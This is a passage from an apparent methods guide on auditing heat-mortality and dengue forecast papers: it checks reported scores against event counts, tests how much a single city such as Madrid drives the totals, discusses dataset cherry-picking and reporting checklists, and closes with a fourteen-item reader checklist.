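1. List every possible pair of hits and correct non-alarms. With Seville's 26 deadly and 10 harmless heatwaves, there are 27 × 11 = 297 pairs.
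2. Calculate all the reported scores for each pair.
3. Keep the pairs that match every printed score, allowing for rounding.
4. If no pair is left, either the scores or the description of the test must be wrong.

Step 4 involves no statistics, so it never wrongly flags a result as long as the reader enters the event counts correctly. It can also recover missing counts. Orense had six heatwaves, five of them deadly, so a recall of 100% means 5 hits and a precision of 83.3% means 1 false alarm. F1 must then be 10/11, or 90.9%.

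Researchers have already used the method to find problems in other fields. Fazekas and Kovács describe an earlier analysis of over 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. Most of the papers ranked algorithms by performance figures that were not directly comparable, even though the studies used the same test images.

The consistency check is weaker for large tests, because with 10,000 cases almost any percentage is possible. For scores averaged over several regions, it supports only four measures, including accuracy and recall. It also can't detect data leakage, because a model that trained on its test years can still produce a consistent set of scores.

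Fazekas and Kovács provide free software for these checks. *mlscorecheck* (2023), a short paper about the software, describes similar tests for forecasts of amounts, based on how scores must relate to each other. For example, the root mean squared error can never be smaller than the mean absolute error. If a dengue paper reports a root mean squared error of 100 cases and a mean absolute error of 120 for the same forecasts, at least one of the figures is wrong.

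### Compare the abstract, the text and the tables

Errors also arise when authors describe a table's results in prose. Readers should find the table cell that supports each number or strong adjective in the abstract and discussion.

The DeepTherm paper claims a false alarm rate of less than 15%. Depending on the definition, the supplement's counts give very different figures.

| Definition | Cities, level 1 | Cities, level 2 | Provinces, level 1 | Provinces, level 2 |
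|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms as a share of all alarms | 21.3% | 33.4% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| False alarms as a share of heatwaves below the level | 64.0% | 33.5% | 40.0% | 36.6% |
| False alarms as a share of all heatwaves | 17.6% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 20.8% |

The claim holds only for provinces at level 1, and only under the first or third definition. It most likely refers to the 14.6% false alarm ratio. The second row gives the false alarm rate. A health official who took the claim to mean that rate would expect an alarm in fewer than 15 of every 100 harmless heatwaves, but the actual number for the provinces is 40.

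In the discussion, Xu and colleagues write that DeepTherm correctly identifies over 75% of level 1 heatwaves and over half of level 2 heatwaves. This is true of total recall and understates it at level 1, where the totals are 89% for provinces and 90% for cities. But it does not hold everywhere. Level 1 recall was 67% in Barcelona province and 70% in Toledo, and DeepTherm caught only 6 of 14 level 2 heatwaves in Madrid province, the most populous of the twelve. If "correctly identifies" refers to accuracy instead, the level 1 total for cities is 74.9%, just below the claimed 75%.

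They also report higher accuracy in places with more heatwaves, and recommend DeepTherm especially for those places. The city counts do not support this. Combined accuracy at level 1 is 74.9% for the five cities with the most heatwaves and 74.8% for the other seven. Madrid had by far the most heatwaves and the third-lowest accuracy. In the provinces, the figures are 82% and 77%, but the smaller group has only 48 heatwaves, so chance could easily explain the gap.

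Xu and colleagues also use the phrase "diverse regions" in the abstract, but they acknowledge as a limitation that infrastructure and resources for adapting to the climate are relatively homogeneous across Spain. "Diverse climates" would have been accurate, because the twelve cities cover several climates.

### See which places supply the cases

The five inland provinces that Xu and colleagues chose for the age-group test had 81% of all the provincial heatwaves, so they also dominate the all-age total. The four provinces with coastal capitals had only 29 heatwaves between them.

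The reader can then remove the largest place and recalculate. Without the city of Madrid, DeepTherm and the constant alarm are each right in 373 of the remaining 483 city heatwaves at level 1. DeepTherm's whole net advantage in the cities comes from Madrid, where it was right 15 more times than the constant alarm. In the other cities, its gains in Córdoba and Valencia cancel its losses in Badajoz and Toledo.

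Madrid also has the lowest share of deadly heatwaves of any city (59%), so a constant alarm does worst there and a model has the most room to improve on it. Its daily death counts are the largest, which makes its labels the least noisy. DeepTherm may work better wherever deaths are numerous, which would also explain why it has more skill in the provinces. That hypothesis is more useful to a health agency than a claim of consistency, because it would give the agency a reason to issue forecasts for large areas rather than small towns. Testing it would require data from other large populations, such as all of Catalonia or Andalusia.

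### Choosing what to report

Checking a paper's published tables can't reveal results that were left out. A researcher who wants to show that a forecast is consistent can choose the regions, test years, lead times, scores and rival models that support this claim, often without meaning to mislead.

The choice of regions could greatly affect DeepTherm's reported accuracy. Of the twelve provinces, the five with the highest level 1 accuracy average 89%, and the five with the lowest average 64%. An author could report either figure from the same forecasts by choosing which five provinces to include.

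Xu and colleagues printed results for all twelve provinces, but their choice of those twelve from Spain's fifty could still have favoured DeepTherm. They state that they gave most weight to population and also considered climate. Nine of the twelve cities are among the country's twelve largest, and the other three are Badajoz, Orense and Toledo. Leaving out those three barely changes the level 1 accuracy (from 74.9% to 74.7% in cities, and from 80.8% to 79.4% in provinces). DeepTherm did worse than a constant alarm in two of the three cities, so they don't seem to have been picked to make it look good.

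The best measurement of this problem comes from general time-series forecasting. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked thirteen forecasting methods on thirteen public datasets covering subjects such as tourism and road traffic, then searched for the smaller sets of datasets on which each method ranked highest. Most papers they reviewed had used three to six datasets.

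| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated | 77% |

Choosing four favorable datasets could make any one of six methods, out of thirteen, look like the best. Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, could still come first with five datasets, although their ranks on single datasets ranged from 1st to 13th. Older statistical methods were generally more stable. The risk of wrongly naming a method the best was about 40% lower with six datasets than with three.

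These figures show how much selecting datasets could matter, but not how often researchers do it. Roque and colleagues count any narrow choice of datasets as cherry-picking, even a random one. Their datasets also differ more from each other than neighbouring provinces do, so the effect on a regional heat forecast is probably smaller. But even if the selection is innocent, the reader can't tell whether a method ranks first because it is good or because of the four datasets chosen.

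*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives an extreme example of how the choice of test datasets can mislead. The archive contains datasets for testing methods that sort time series into classes. The paper proposes a deliberately silly method, which deletes the first quarter of every series and then compares the rest in the usual way. This method clearly beats the usual comparison on twenty chosen datasets, but not on the full archive. The paper also quotes published studies that used 22 datasets, or 48 out of 85, without giving a reason. It points out that nobody can rule out cherry-picking without a stated reason, though it doesn't accuse those studies of it.

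Selection of scores is harder to see, but it can leave traces in large collections of papers. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) collected AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers and found more than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer just below. Researchers often call AUCs above these thresholds "good" or "excellent", which gives them a reason to re-analyse their data until they pass one. An AUC of 0.81 in a single paper does not show that the score was selected.

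Authors can also present results selectively through their wording. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* examined 62 studies of cancer prediction models published in 2019. In 27%, the results did not match the methods because the researchers had added analyses or left out planned ones. In 56%, the title, abstract or main text contained an overly strong or leading word. Of the 36 studies where comparing models was relevant, 32 did so in the discussion, and most supported the comparison with measures of how well a model ranks patients. Those measures alone are weak support, because a model can rank patients well and still predict twice as many deaths as occur. These reviews include no comparable count for heat or dengue forecasts. Cancer research may differ, but forecasters face the same temptation to overstate their results.

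The choice of lead time and comparison method can matter as much as the choice of region. A paper could truthfully report only SARIMAX's one-month result in Bangladesh, or compare the global dengue study's ensemble only with the simple rule it beat in São Paulo.

A reader can look for signs of selective reporting in three places. The methods section usually names the regions and years, so any that are missing from the results need an explanation. Earlier versions of the paper, conference abstracts and funding proposals may list tests that the published version omits. If other papers on the same disease use a standard set of regions or a standard score, any departure from it also needs an explanation.

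### Safeguards

The most direct protection is a plan written before anyone scores the model. For a heat forecast, the plan should specify the regions, test years, outcome, baseline method, lead times, scores, reference forecast, rule for leaving out data, and how much the results can vary and still be called consistent. Muslim and colleagues wrote such a plan for their study of depression after birth. A plan is less convincing when the test data are already public. Spain's daily deaths are online, so a researcher could look at the 2022 results before writing the plan.

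*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) advises releasing the forecasts themselves with a date, a version number and a permanent identifier. If they are released before the event, anyone can check that they were made in advance and compare them with deaths or cases once the records are complete. The archive has to contain every forecast, because otherwise a team could publish only the ones that turned out to be accurate.

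In a common forecasting challenge, the organisers make most of the choices that authors would otherwise make themselves. In the Brazilian dengue challenge, every team forecasts the same states and seasons from the same starting dates, and the organisers score all the forecasts the same way. They also publish the exclusions. Coelho reports that of 19 submitted models, three were ineligible because of methodological problems and one came without forecasts.

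Selection could still make a team look better than it is. One team, D-fense, seems to have entered four of the fifteen models in the final analysis. If all fifteen were equally good, a team with four entries would have a 27% chance of coming first, compared with 7% for a team with one. Teams can also quote only their best regions in a press release, so any claim should be based on the organisers' full table. The organisers' own claim that the ensemble is "more consistent across states" also needs checking, which a reader can do by comparing the spread of the ensemble's 27 state scores with the spread of the best single model's.

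Reporting checklists help with papers outside a challenge. Pollett and colleagues present EPIFORGE, a list of 19 items that studies of epidemic forecasts should report. They invited 69 modellers and users of forecasts to rate draft items from 1 to 10. Of these, 46 took part, and items with an average of at least 8 went straight into the list. Several items address problems in this audit:

- whether the team made the forecasts in real time or afterwards (item 4)
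- how the team validated the model, including how many models it considered at each stage (item 10)
- a comparison with a benchmark, such as a seasonal average (item 12)
- the forecast horizon and the reason for choosing it (item 13)
- how far the results may apply to other populations (item 19)

EPIFORGE covers infectious diseases, but most of it also applies to heat forecasts. DeepTherm would do well on code, data sources and stated limitations. It would do less well on item 4, because Xu and colleagues call their evaluation real-time although they ran it on past years, and on item 12, because they include no simple benchmark.

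None of EPIFORGE's 19 items requires a score for each region, so a team could complete them all and still report one national average with a comment that the model should generalise. Pollett and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, since they wrote EPIFORGE to standardise reporting and not to advise scientists on how to forecast. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning, does have an item for reporting performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

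Grading studies by their total checklist score can mislead. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of the risk from dengue and related viruses, rated studies from 0 to 2 on each of nine criteria drawn from EPIFORGE. Studies that scored more than 15 of the 18 points were rated "very high". A study could score 0 on one criterion, even one about validation, and still get the top rating with 16 points. A missing validation should outweigh all the other criteria when a study claims consistent performance.

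### A one-page checklist

Readers with little time should begin with questions 1 to 4, which they can answer from the paper's main table alone. A forecast that fails one of them can still be useful, but the authors should narrow the claim.

| | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many events did each region, age group and year have? | Percentages without counts |
| 2 | What would a constant alarm, last year's value or the seasonal average score? | Comparisons only with other complex models |
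| 3 | Which places supply most of the cases, and what is the score without the largest? | A total that one city determines |
| 4 | Does every number in the abstract have a definition and a matching cell in a table? | A "false alarm rate" without a formula |
| 5 | Do the printed scores follow from the counts? | Impossible percentages, or rows that don't add up |
| 6 | Is this the newest version of the paper? | Scores that changed without an explanation |
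| 7 | Does the claim concern later years, new places, population groups or unusual years? | "Across regions" when the model trained on every region |
| 8 | Where do the observed deaths or cases come from? | An outcome calculated with the forecast's own curve or baseline |
| 9 | Did the model use only information available on the forecast date? | Recorded weather, completed case counts, or settings chosen on the test years |
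| 10 | Do all the regions and years in the methods section appear in the results? | Missing rows without a reason |
| 11 | How wide is the interval for the worst region? | "No significant difference" from a handful of events |
| 12 | Who chose the regions, years, lead times, scores and rivals, and when? | No plan, or one written after the data became public |
| 13 | Did the authors publish any forecasts before the event? | An archive with gaps |
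| 14 | What result would have counted as inconsistent? | No tolerance set in advance |
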